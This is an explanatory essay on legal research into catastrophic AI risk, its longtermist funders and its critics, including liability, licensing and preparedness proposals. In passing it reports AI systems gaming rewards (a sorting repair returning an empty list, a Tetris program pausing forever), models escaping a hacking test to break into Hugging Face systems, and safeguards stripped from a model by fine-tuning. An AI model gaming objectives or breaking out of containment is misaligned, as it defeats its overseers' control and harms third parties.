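# Legal academics' criticism of longtermist-funded legal research on AI, and the replies

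## The legal research in dispute and who pays for it

Since about 2017, a few donors concerned with human extinction and the long-term future have funded legal research on how to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. The researchers study questions such as who should pay when an AI system causes a disaster, whether a government may shut down a dangerous model, and what the European Union's AI Act requires of companies that build the most capable systems. Other legal academics object to this work, or to the way of thinking behind it. They argue that talk of catastrophe is speculative, draws attention away from harm that AI already does, favours rules that suit the industry, and serves people who are already powerful.

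An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers the risk of any very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover. A lawyer can therefore work on catastrophic risk without holding any view about the distant future.

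Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Strong longtermism holds that those effects matter most. Its proponents usually argue that future people count as much as living people and may vastly outnumber them. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find how to do the most good. Its members also give to global health and animal welfare. Much of the money for the legal research comes from donors in or close to the movement. Scholars who take that money need not be longtermists, and some scholars share the donors' worries but are not funded by them.

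Critics usually contrast these ideas with present harms, meaning the discrimination, surveillance, error and job loss that AI systems already cause. The research they criticize is catastrophic-risk legal scholarship, which means legal research on preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI, whoever pays for it.

### From a gift to UCLA to an institute in Washington and Cambridge

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, recommended one of the first large gifts, $1,536,222, for an ordinary law school, that of the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, Professor Edward Parson and Assistant Professor Richard Re would hire two fellows for three years to do academic research on the governance of advanced AI, publish papers and hold workshops. The circle is small, and the same people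 recur in it. Helen Toner, who handled the grant, later sat on the board of OpenAI, and in 2025 she spoke to the summer fellows of the institute that now dominates the field.

According to *Institute for Law and AI*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, the idea for that institute came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in about 2018, and the Legal Priorities Project followed in 2020. In January 2021 the project's founder, Christoph Winter, and several colleagues published a research agenda. Effective altruists ask which problems charity should address first, and the agenda applied that question to law.

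AI was then one of several subjects. In its annual report on 2022, the Legal Priorities Project described surveys on whether law professors and the public favour legal protection for future generations, a study of legal ways to reduce biological risk, and a paper arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce existential risk. The equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers did this work. The project also openly aimed to build a field. It ran a week-long summer institute in Oxford that drew 473 applicants, 85% of whom had little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

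The same annual report announced a turn to AI, partly because staff now expected very powerful AI sooner than they had in 2020. ChatGPT had made lawyers and officials take the subject seriously, and researchers had begun to agree on measures worth pursuing, such as safety evaluations. Staff also expected diminishing returns from further work on future generations. Another reason was reputational. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and staff found legal academics and policymakers less receptive to explicitly longtermist work afterwards.

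By February 2024 the Legal Priorities Project was advertising a fellowship under a new name, the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. It had previously described its work as research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". LawAI now states its aims as security, welfare and the rule of law on its website, in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the phrase "existential risk" occurs only in the biography of a former fellow. Critics who quote the 2021 agenda are therefore quoting language the institute no longer uses to present itself. It is harder to tell whether its purpose also changed, since the staff had counted the unpopularity of longtermism among the reasons for their new strategy.

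LawAI now does much more than publish journal articles. It proposes "law-following AI", AI agents built to refuse illegal actions, and publishes a commentary on the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern general-purpose models. In 2025 Winter advised the European AI Office on the code of practice that accompanies those rules, and LawAI's American team briefed congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Two former LawAI research scholars took jobs at the European AI Office that year. LawAI (2026) reported that in August 2026 the institute co-hosted a Washington event on AI agents that had escaped their test environments, where its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reporting. Some of the research feeds into legislation, so anyone who objects to it has practical as well as academic grounds for concern.

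### The professors' network

Professors who already had posts formed a second body. In August 2023 more than twenty legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) set out what the meeting had agreed on, listed research questions, and announced a new network, the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), where scholars could workshop papers.

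Their starting point differs from that of the Legal Priorities Project in 2021. The eight authors, all law professors or law school fellows, defined their concern as large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", with examples ranging from bioterrorism and cyberattacks to mass surveillance and totalitarianism. Their argument does not depend on future generations. Several of their questions could also appear in their critics' work, though listing a question does not commit them to an answer: whether safety rules would raise barriers to entry and hamper competition, how to distribute the benefits of AI fairly, and how to avoid regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

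CLAIR and LawAI are separate organisations that share some people. Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama co-directs CLAIR and is also a senior research affiliate of LawAI, according to LawAI's *Prof Yonathan A. Arbel*. Six of the eight people who wrote the 2024 agenda appear on LawAI's 2025 team list as visiting fellows or research affiliates.

### The money

The amount of money LawAI receives is public, but its donors mostly are not. In the table below, the figures to 2024 come from the institute's tax filings, which the American newsroom ProPublica reproduces under the institute's original legal name, *Legal Priorities Inc*. The 2025 figure comes from LawAI's annual report.

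| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 |
| 2025 | – | $5.1 million |

LawAI's revenue rose eightfold in 2024, and 98% of it came from contributions. The institute ended that year with about $6 million in net assets, up from $226,000 a year earlier. It then spent heavily on growth, increasing its staff from 20 to 28 during 2025. In its annual report, LawAI describes itself as independent of commercial and political influence and thanks foundations and individual donors without naming any. ProPublica's summary of its filings doesn't name any donors either.

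The funding sources are clearer for the earlier years. The Legal Priorities Project acknowledged that it had relied primarily on large grantmakers in the effective altruism community, and said it wanted to avoid depending on a handful of donors. An older version of its wiki entry on the EA Forum lists grants received by July 2022: nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, more than $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Any forum user can edit the entry, so the figures may be wrong, but they are consistent with the filings. If they are right, the Future Fund supplied about half of the project's revenue up to the end of 2022. The fund closed when FTX collapsed, and the project's revenue fell by a third in 2023.

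Open Philanthropy, the funder critics tend to think of first, accounts for a small part of the documented total. It lists a grant of $170,000 to the Legal Priorities Project for general support and another of $34,000 for research on litigation in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety. A third grant, of $75,000, paid for a summer fellowship in law and AI, and Open Philanthropy listed it under its work on risks from advanced AI. The three grants total $279,000, which is less than a fifth of the UCLA gift and about a fortieth of the $11.2 million that the project and its successor received between 2020 and 2024. Open Philanthropy may have made other grants to LawAI, but these three cannot explain the jump in 2024.

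Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, remains by far the largest donor in the wider field of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of donors on the EA Forum, puts its AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. LawAI spent $5.1 million from all sources in 2025, little more than one per cent of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants that year. Law is a small part of these donors' budgets, but that sum pays for a great deal of legal research.

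One of LawAI's current donors has identified itself: Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. It lists the institute in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. In *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)*, it explains that lawmakers lack specialist legal advice and that AI could be disruptive enough "to affect the trajectory of human civilization". The second reason reflects a long-term view that has become less prominent in LawAI's description of itself.

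CLAIR's known funding is much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where invited evaluators recommend how to divide the money. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $134,000 for CLAIR's general support and $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had hosted the 2023 workshop. The fund warns that some recommended grants may fall through. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list CLAIR or LawAI, but it does list two other legal groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology ($150,000) and the Legal Safety Lab ($101,000).

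### Who is paid, and for what

These researchers' ties to the donors vary a good deal, so some objections are stronger against some researchers than against others, though critics often treat them as one group.

The closest tie is a salary that depends on donations. LawAI's tax filings have listed Winter, Cullen O'Keefe, Charlie Bullock and Matthijs Maas as paid staff, and Winter's pay in 2024 was $192,500. Winter is also an assistant professor at Cambridge, so the institute and the university overlap even here. O'Keefe has a tie to industry as well. In 2022 he and Jade Leung, both then at OpenAI, held two of the five seats on the Legal Priorities Project's board. Both left the board in September 2023, according to ProPublica, and O'Keefe became the institute's director of research.

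Some university professors have received documented support of a quite different kind. At UCLA, the money went to the law school so that Parson and Re could hire fellows. Noam Kolt leads the Governance of AI Lab at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, to which Coefficient Giving granted $2,724,999 in June 2025, according to a copy of the funder's database in Longterm Wiki's *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* (2026). That is more than LawAI spent in all of 2024. Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both established scholars of environmental and administrative law, won second prizes in the Legal Priorities Project's 2022 competition on cost-benefit analysis. The prizes ranged from $2,500 to $30,000. Outside judges read the entries without the authors' names, and the project's staff took no part. Those prizes alone are weak grounds for calling either man a longtermist-funded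 scholar.

A larger number of professors have public ties to LawAI, but it does not state which of their titles carry pay. Peter Salib and Alan Rozenshtein are visiting senior fellows, and Gabriel Weil is a non-resident senior fellow. Arbel, Kevin Frazier, Chinmayi Sharma and John Bliss are research affiliates. Bliss also spent a year in residence at the Legal Priorities Project and wrote a study of its advocates. Weil, who teaches at Touro University and writes on liability for AI disasters, has also served on the boards of two AI safety groups, according to Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*, though this does not show that he was paid.

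Some professors appear to share the concern without taking the money. The most likely examples are Ryan Copus of the University of Missouri-Kansas City and Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, who signed the 2024 agenda but are not on LawAI's team list. The evidence is thin, since either could have a grant from elsewhere. The charge that donors steer the research is strongest against people whose salaries depend on those donors, and has hardly any force against a tenured professor who takes nothing from them. The objection that the premises are too speculative for law applies equally to Tokson and Bullock, however they are funded.

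### The critics

The critics fall roughly into two groups. One is technology-law scholars, whose established academic field covers privacy, online platforms and automated decisions about such things as credit or welfare benefits. They usually study present harms, and their objections tend to concern what lawmakers neglect while preparing for catastrophe and which firms can best afford to comply with the resulting rules.

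Critical legal scholars ask how law creates and protects unequal power. They are more likely to ask who gains when a few companies and their wealthy supporters define what counts as the danger, and why people already harmed by automated systems had so little say in that definition. Some writers belong to both groups. A privacy scholar, for example, may well work in the critical tradition.

Most of the published criticism, from either side, concerns talk of existential risk in general, usually warnings by the heads of AI companies, open letters about extinction and the philosophy of longtermism. It seldom names LawAI, CLAIR or the UCLA programme, so how far it applies to the legal research depends on how much that research has in common with those targets. An objection to ranking the far future above the living applies directly to the Legal Priorities Project as it described itself in 2021,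 but hardly at all to the agenda of Arbel and colleagues, which mostly concerns risks to people alive today. The complaint that catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination and everyday error applies to both, because it concerns how lawyers and legislators spend their time and doesn't depend on any claim about future generations.

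## The case for legal research on catastrophic AI risk

Arbel and colleagues based their 2024 agenda on what AI systems could already do. Language models could explain how to make explosives and chemical weapons, and how to obtain and release a pandemic virus. They could help programmers write code, which also made them useful to anyone attacking the computers that power grids, water supplies and hospitals depend on. Companies were also building AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and connecting them to search engines, robotic arms and infrastructure controls. An agent might pursue a goal that profits its maker and harms everyone else, or do something its maker never intended. Competition between firms and between countries gives developers reasons to hurry, and such complex systems are very hard for outsiders to audit.

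The eight scholars define AI safety as the study and reduction of short-term and long-term risks to life, bodily integrity, individual autonomy and the environment. This definition covers harms as small as a medical chatbot injuring one patient and as large as a pandemic. Their 64 questions include whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking" that requires compensation under the US Constitution, and whether rival companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development. Other questions concern fair distribution, regulatory capture and the environmental harm from training AI systems. None of the questions mentions discrimination, one of the present harms that critics raise most often.

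Legislators are already writing AI law, whether or not scholars help them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150. The bills deal with deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI, but the press calls them all "AI legislation", which makes it hard to see what problem each one is meant to solve.

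### A problem lawyers already know

A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has separate interests and whom the principal can't always watch. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and clients with lawyers. Arbel and colleagues regard the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, as another case of it.

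Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) develop this comparison in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who hires a painter to paint a house white also wants the windows and the cat left unpainted, but no contract can list every such expectation. Rewards go wrong for a similar reason. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded staff for the number of accounts customers opened, and staff opened millions of fake ones. Programmers have had the same trouble with software. When researchers set GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, to improve a sorting routine, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. A program rewarded for lasting as long as possible at Tetris paused the game indefinitely.

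The comparison is a good reason to consult lawyers, who have long experience with incomplete instructions and badly chosen incentives. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since the Tetris program hurt nobody. The comparison is also limited because, as Arbel, Tokson and Lin acknowledge, AI systems do not have human motives, such as a manager's fear of prison or a painter's wish to be hired again. Nobody knows whether a legal penalty would influence software similarly, so most of the proposals target the companies that build it.

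Arbel and colleagues also want lawyers to anticipate these risks before they cause harm. Courts usually learn from accidents. When boilers explode, the injured sue, and over many such cases judges work out how much care a boiler-maker owes. This method works only if people survive the accidents and can learn from them. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation, killing as many people as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and setting off a war. No sum of money could compensate for that, so law is useful only if it makes the attack less likely. Acting early also keeps options open, because a later government can relax a precaution that proved unnecessary but can't undo an irreversible disaster.

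### Rules for the technology itself

In 2023 an IBM representative urged Congress to regulate only the uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and to leave the underlying technology alone. Arbel, Tokson and Lin think this would be a grave mistake. They propose "systemic regulation", meaning rules that apply to AI as a technology, from research and training onwards, in addition to rules for particular uses.

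Arbel, Tokson and Lin give four reasons. First, some dangers come with the technology wherever anyone uses it. A system that sorts people by patterns in historical data, for example, tends to repeat historical discrimination, whether a bank or a court runs it. Second, there are so many dangers that passing a separate law for each would be slow and leave gaps. Third, people use general-purpose systems in ways the developers never planned, and nobody can easily recall a model after its release. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on extra training that removed the safeguards from a Meta model, which then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. (Arbel, Tokson and Lin grant that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon.) Fourth, new harms will appear that no legislator has foreseen, and a general review of each system might catch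 some of them.

In practice, a company would need a licence from a regulator before it developed a new system or applied AI in a new setting, and would have to justify its plans on grounds such as safety, accuracy and non-discrimination. Regulators would look at the system's design, objectives, training and testing, because an error at any of these stages may be impossible to fix later. At OpenAI, for example, a programming error reversed the sign of a reward, so a language model learned to produce the text that human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep while the training ran and found out only when it had finished. The model produced obscene text but caused no serious harm. Arbel, Tokson and Lin would still have regulators treat such an event as a major accident.

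They would go further with AI that improves itself or acts with great autonomy, for which they consider precautionary rules or outright prohibition appropriate. They want regulators to be cautious about letting companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, and they would require AI companies to spend significant sums on alignment research. They would also keep the courts open to people harmed by AI, partly because a lawsuit can bring a dangerous system to public notice sooner than lobbying does.

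When the article appeared, its three authors acknowledged that they could point to no serious harm from a misaligned system. There has since been a better example. In July 2026, as LawAI recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house when they got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law that covered only the uses of AI would barely have applied, because the incident began during a test inside the developer's own company. The incident is therefore strong evidence for regulating development as well as use, though it is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since the damage was limited.

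Arbel, Tokson and Lin don't think a large-scale AI disaster is likely, and they think an existential one is even less likely. Their argument for acting anyway relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose light regulation would probably make everyone richer but might end in disaster, while strict regulation would give up some of that wealth but rule out the disaster. A decision-maker following maximin would choose strict regulation without having to estimate how probable the disaster is.

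The obvious objection is that the rule gives up enormous benefits to avoid a remote possibility. Arbel, Tokson and Lin reply that many of the benefits bring harms with them, as when automation creates wealth but puts people out of work. They add that regulation is not a ban, that a government could relax it in an emergency (such as an approaching asteroid that AI could help with), and that a society that goes slowly now can speed up later. These are good replies to someone who wants no regulation at all, but they don't settle how strict the licence should be. The rule can't settle that either, because almost any activity could conceivably lead to catastrophe. The three scholars therefore limit it to "plausible" worst cases and "non-trivial" risks. Somebody then has to judge how probable each risk is, and whether anyone can do that for AI is one of the main points in dispute with the critics.

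### Preparing for events that nobody predicts

The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that hardly anyone expects but that has enormous effects and seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt applies the term to large-scale harm from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. Kolt's main examples are much less severe than extinction. Systems that talk to millions of people might gradually shift a society's values or sway its elections. Faulty AI-written code might spread security holes through widely used software. Researchers repurposed a drug-discovery tool, and within six hours it had designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons.

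Such harms are hard to foresee because progress in AI is hard to predict. One model failed completely at certain logic and mathematics questions and then, after longer training, got nearly all of them right. Kolt acknowledges that some researchers doubt whether these sudden jumps are real. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on them, because developers can also miss an ability they never tested for.

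Kolt then explains why companies won't solve the problem on their own. Each developer fears that a rival will release a better product first, so it sees time spent on safety as time lost. Most of the harm also falls on other people. For example, a tool that helps programmers write software might sometimes insert a security flaw. The programmers would suffer a little, but the people who later use the software would suffer most, and they may never have heard of the company that made the tool. They would struggle to prove that the company was responsible, and each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, even if their combined losses are more than the company could pay.

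In 2024 Kolt found that the rules then proposed in America and Europe dealt poorly with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, with the spread of AI tools to people who would misuse them, and with damage to institutions as opposed to individuals. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, for example, addressed its principles to "you", the individual citizen, but an election can be corrupted without any one voter having much of a claim. Part of this criticism is now out of date, because Kolt was criticising a draft of the EU's AI Act and the final Act has rules for general-purpose models.

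Kolt offers five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" to fill the gaps. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm by collecting information through their own tests of new systems, compulsory disclosure by developers, and protection for whistleblowers. They should use several unrelated methods at once, as an investor holds different assets, so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest. That might include rules for chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers, and competing private auditors instead of a single inspector. Their methods should still work when there are far more AI systems to watch. Kolt doubts that requiring human oversight would meet this test, since people are slow and expensive, but automated auditing might do better.

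The fourth principle is experiment, and Kolt's proposal for it is unusually concrete. A regulator could pay members of the public to find flaws in high-risk systems, randomly assign them different levels of reward, and compare the results. It could then plant flaws and see whether anyone reported them. Few governments make policy this way, and the proposal is perhaps the most original part of the article.

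The last principle is that cost-benefit analysis should give more weight to the worst outcomes. Kolt is more guarded about this than Arbel, Tokson and Lin. Kolt criticises the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts safety above everything, for ignoring what society loses by going without a technology. Kolt also notes that Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar whose account of maximin both articles draw on, considers the rule generally unsuitable for public policy. Sunstein recommends it only for special cases, such as when nobody can put a probability on the danger, and Kolt believes that AI is such a case.

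Regulators can prepare for an event that is unpredictable by definition, just as governments stockpile masks and train epidemiologists without knowing which virus will come next. Most of Kolt's measures are of this sort. They would help a regulator notice and respond to many kinds of trouble, including some much smaller than a catastrophe. They would also require a good deal of money and expertise, and Kolt concedes that badly designed rules could hold back work on safety itself.

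### Making developers pay in advance

Gabriel Weil would rely less on regulators and more on courts. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. In theory, a company that expects to pay for every injury it causes, including injuries to strangers, will spend money on preventing them wherever prevention costs less. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of a much longer law review article, Weil gives two reasons why American tort law would not have this effect on the builders of advanced AI.

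Victims would normally have to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that the company neglected and that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, not building the system doesn't count as such a precaution. If even its makers don't fully understand the system, there may be no precaution that qualifies. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already does this for a few abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for general readers, Weil gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. Judges could add the training and release of unpredictable AI systems to these activities without waiting for a legislature.

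The other difficulty is that the worst cases will never reach a court. After human extinction there would be nobody left to sue, and even much smaller disasters could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in these cases. If so, a developer could pay in full for every injury that reached court and still not pay for most of the expected harm it causes.

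Weil's solution is punitive damages, which a court orders on top of compensation. When a smaller accident of a kind related to the larger danger reaches court, the company would also pay for the catastrophe it risked. Weil describes this as pulling the liability forward.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that releasing a certain AI system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is the cost multiplied by the probability:

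$10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $10 million

No court will ever collect this $10 million, because the company would be bankrupt, or worse, if the disaster happened. Now suppose that the same release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller accident, in which the system escapes human control for a few hours and damages another firm's computers. The victim can sue over that. For the company to bear the whole expected cost of the disaster, the extra damages multiplied by the probability of the smaller accident must also equal $10 million:

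extra damages = $10 million ÷ 1/1,000 = $10 billion

The company would owe this sum in addition to compensation for the damaged computers. The sum looks far out of proportion to the accident, but the company has only one chance in a thousand of paying it. On the day of the release, its expected cost to the company is therefore $10 million, equal to the expected harm that the company would otherwise have imposed on everyone else without paying for it.

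The result depends heavily on how common the smaller accidents are:

| Chance of the smaller accident | Extra damages per accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion |

The damages are manageable if small accidents are frequent, but they grow as accidents become rarer, until no company could pay them and the original problem returns. In the comments below the summary, a reader raises the possibility of a disaster without warning, and Weil concedes that the scheme would not work well if small accidents of the relevant kind were rare, or if the people in charge of AI companies expected them to be. Weil is not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about disasters that come without warning.

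Weil also raises a subtler difficulty. Suppose the company halves the chance of the smaller accident without making the disaster any less likely. If the court still awards $10 billion, the company's expected bill falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the rule would reward companies for suppressing the warning signs. Weil proposes making the damages depend on how closely the two risks move together. A company would owe the extra sum only to the extent that the best precautions against the accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened and how that probability would have changed under different precautions. In a follow-up post on punitive damages, Weil invites technical safety researchers to help lay the groundwork for such calculations.

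Existing law is also an obstacle, because courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that might have happened and didn't. Weil thinks judges have the power to change both rules but expects the change to require legislation. A statute could also make the liability clear before the first accident and require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. An insurer that stood to lose money might refuse to cover a reckless project even if the company's own managers saw no danger in it. Weil was still defending all these elements in a talk at Harvard in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

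Other tort scholars are unconvinced by parts of this. Mark Geistfeld, who is drafting the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could greatly raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that tort law is for now the main law governing the most advanced AI, but only because there is so little regulation that applies before harm occurs. In an article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, Ramakrishnan gave tort law the role of a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others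 without paying for them.

Much of this disagreement is about whether victims can find out who harmed them. Weil expects that they often can, because many AI harms, unlike those of greenhouse gases, will be traceable to one system and the company that made it. Kolt's example of the faulty programming tool suggests the opposite, and Arbel, Tokson and Lin also expect that many harms will be hard to trace, which is one reason they want licences. Each side is probably right about some harms. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers may leave records that lead to its developer, and Weil's scheme suits harms of that kind. If thousands of chatbots slowly corrupted public debate, there would be nobody in particular to sue, so Kolt's scheme would suit that case better.

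### How much of this depends on longtermism

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million, which is more than ten times the number officially attributed to Covid-19 and leaves out everyone not yet born. Someone who accepted the 1% would have an overwhelming reason to want the risk reduced, even if they cared nothing for future generations. Many critics reject the assumed 1%, but that is an objection to the forecast rather than to longtermism.

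Most of the legal arguments don't depend on concern about what happens after 2100. These include the comparison with the principal-agent problem, the case for licences and the complaint that developers don't bear the costs of their risks. Arbel and colleagues wrote mostly about dangers to people alive today, and Kolt is concerned with elections, infrastructure and public debate over the coming years and decades.

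Arbel, Tokson and Lin do go further in one passage. They first count extinction as the death of everyone then living, and ask the reader to imagine all the deaths of the Covid-19 pandemic happening again every hour, for months, until nobody was left. They then say that the loss would be far greater than this, because it would end the human story early and take away much of the meaning of what people have already done. A longtermist would welcome this claim about the value of humanity's future, but the conclusion about licences does not depend on it, because the deaths of everyone then living are enough to support that conclusion.

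In Weil's scheme, longtermism would make even less practical difference. If the disaster in the earlier example were extinction, and each living person's death counted as a loss of $10 million, the total loss would be $80,000 trillion. With the same invented probabilities, the expected harm would be $80 billion, and the extra damages for each smaller accident would be $80 trillion. No company could pay more than a small fraction of that, so adding the value of future generations would increase the damages without changing what a court could collect.

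Longtermism begins to matter when the probability of extinction is very small. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths among the living would be 8,000, which is serious but well below the number who die on American roads in a year. If it were one in a billion, the number would be eight. A legislator who counted only the living would then give other problems priority, but a strong longtermist might still put that risk above almost everything else because of the vast number of people who might otherwise live in the future.

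## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

A legislator who spends an afternoon on human extinction can't spend the same afternoon on facial recognition. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI, has twice raised this opportunity cost in criticising people who treat AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

### Calo's argument

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) introduced lawyers and officials to the problems that AI was already causing, a year after Congress held its first hearings on the subject. Calo considered an AI apocalypse very unlikely, but he thought the strongest argument against dwelling on it was that officials might overlook harm AI was already doing, and funders might lose interest in research on that harm. He called this danger an "AI Policy Winter", a term he borrowed from the information scientist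 Solon Barocas. It refers to the "AI Winter" of the late 1980s, when money for AI research dwindled.

Calo granted that if AI posed any risk to humanity at all, the subject deserved some thought and debate. He objected to giving it disproportionate attention, so showing that the risk is greater than zero doesn't answer his objection.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including many technology executives. Calo replied in an essay for Undark, an online science magazine. He argued that society can in theory deal with both kinds of danger, but that in practice "money and attention are finite", and putting speculative risks above present harms has a significant downside. He thought the signatories came close to admitting this by using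 the word "priority". That reads a lot into one word, since they compared extinction with pandemics and nuclear war and didn't say that discrimination or job loss should wait. But volunteers who had helped to collect the signatures reported in TIME that distraction from present harms was the concern they heard most often.

The Undark essay partly undercuts the claim about money. Calo predicted that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers, and donations to computer science labs. He called this a pittance beside the cost of dealing with job loss, inequality and environmental damage. Work that cheap can't take much money from anything else, so the loss would have to come through attention. A government that has hosted a conference on extinction may feel that it has dealt with AI, and companies may avoid more expensive demands (Calo suspects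 that some executives would welcome this). This version of the argument is more plausible but much harder to test, because there are no records of how governments and companies divide their attention.

Calo's 2017 essay answered the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and his 2023 essay answered the people who signed the statement. Neither essay was about legal academics, and the Legal Priorities Project did not exist when he first made the argument. The argument applies to catastrophic-risk legal scholarship only if that scholarship uses up something that work on present harms needs.

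People outside law have made similar arguments. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday"; *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues for dealing with more urgent harms first, especially because researchers have limited resources. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. Their argument is the closest to the legal dispute because it concerns institutions' agendas.

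### What the critics want law to do

The harms in Calo's 2017 essay include software that works worse for some groups than others, secret algorithms that help judges sentence defendants, surveillance using pattern recognition, and job losses. He also worried that a handful of companies held far more data than anyone else, so that AI would serve their profits before the public. The Undark essay adds chatbots that make up facts, and the energy and minerals that AI consumes.

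Some of the remedies Calo discusses are unglamorous. Governments could hire technical experts, so that they no longer have to take a company's word for what its product does. They could refuse to buy AI systems that fall short on privacy or security, which would push the whole market towards better practice. They could pay for social scientists to study AI's effects.

Other remedies would make it easier for outsiders to inspect AI systems. A defendant may want to know how a program produced the risk score a judge used in sentencing, but the company that wrote the program can claim that the method is a trade secret. Researchers who test a system without permission may fear prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, or a lawsuit under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Calo reports that a number of experts want lawmakers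 to plan to remove these barriers. He meant the essay to map the problems and tried not to prejudge the answers.

### Donors and lawyers

Calo's objection applies to legal scholarship on catastrophic risk only if money and labour are limited, the same donors and lawyers would otherwise have funded or done work on present harms, and the reforms proposed in that scholarship would do little about those harms.

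LawAI's known donors probably wouldn't have funded work on privacy law instead. If they hadn't funded work on AI, they would most likely have funded more of the Legal Priorities Project's early work on biological risk and future generations, or something even further from technology law. This argument is weaker for the years since 2024, because most of LawAI's recent donors are unknown, and some of them might otherwise have given to civil liberties groups.

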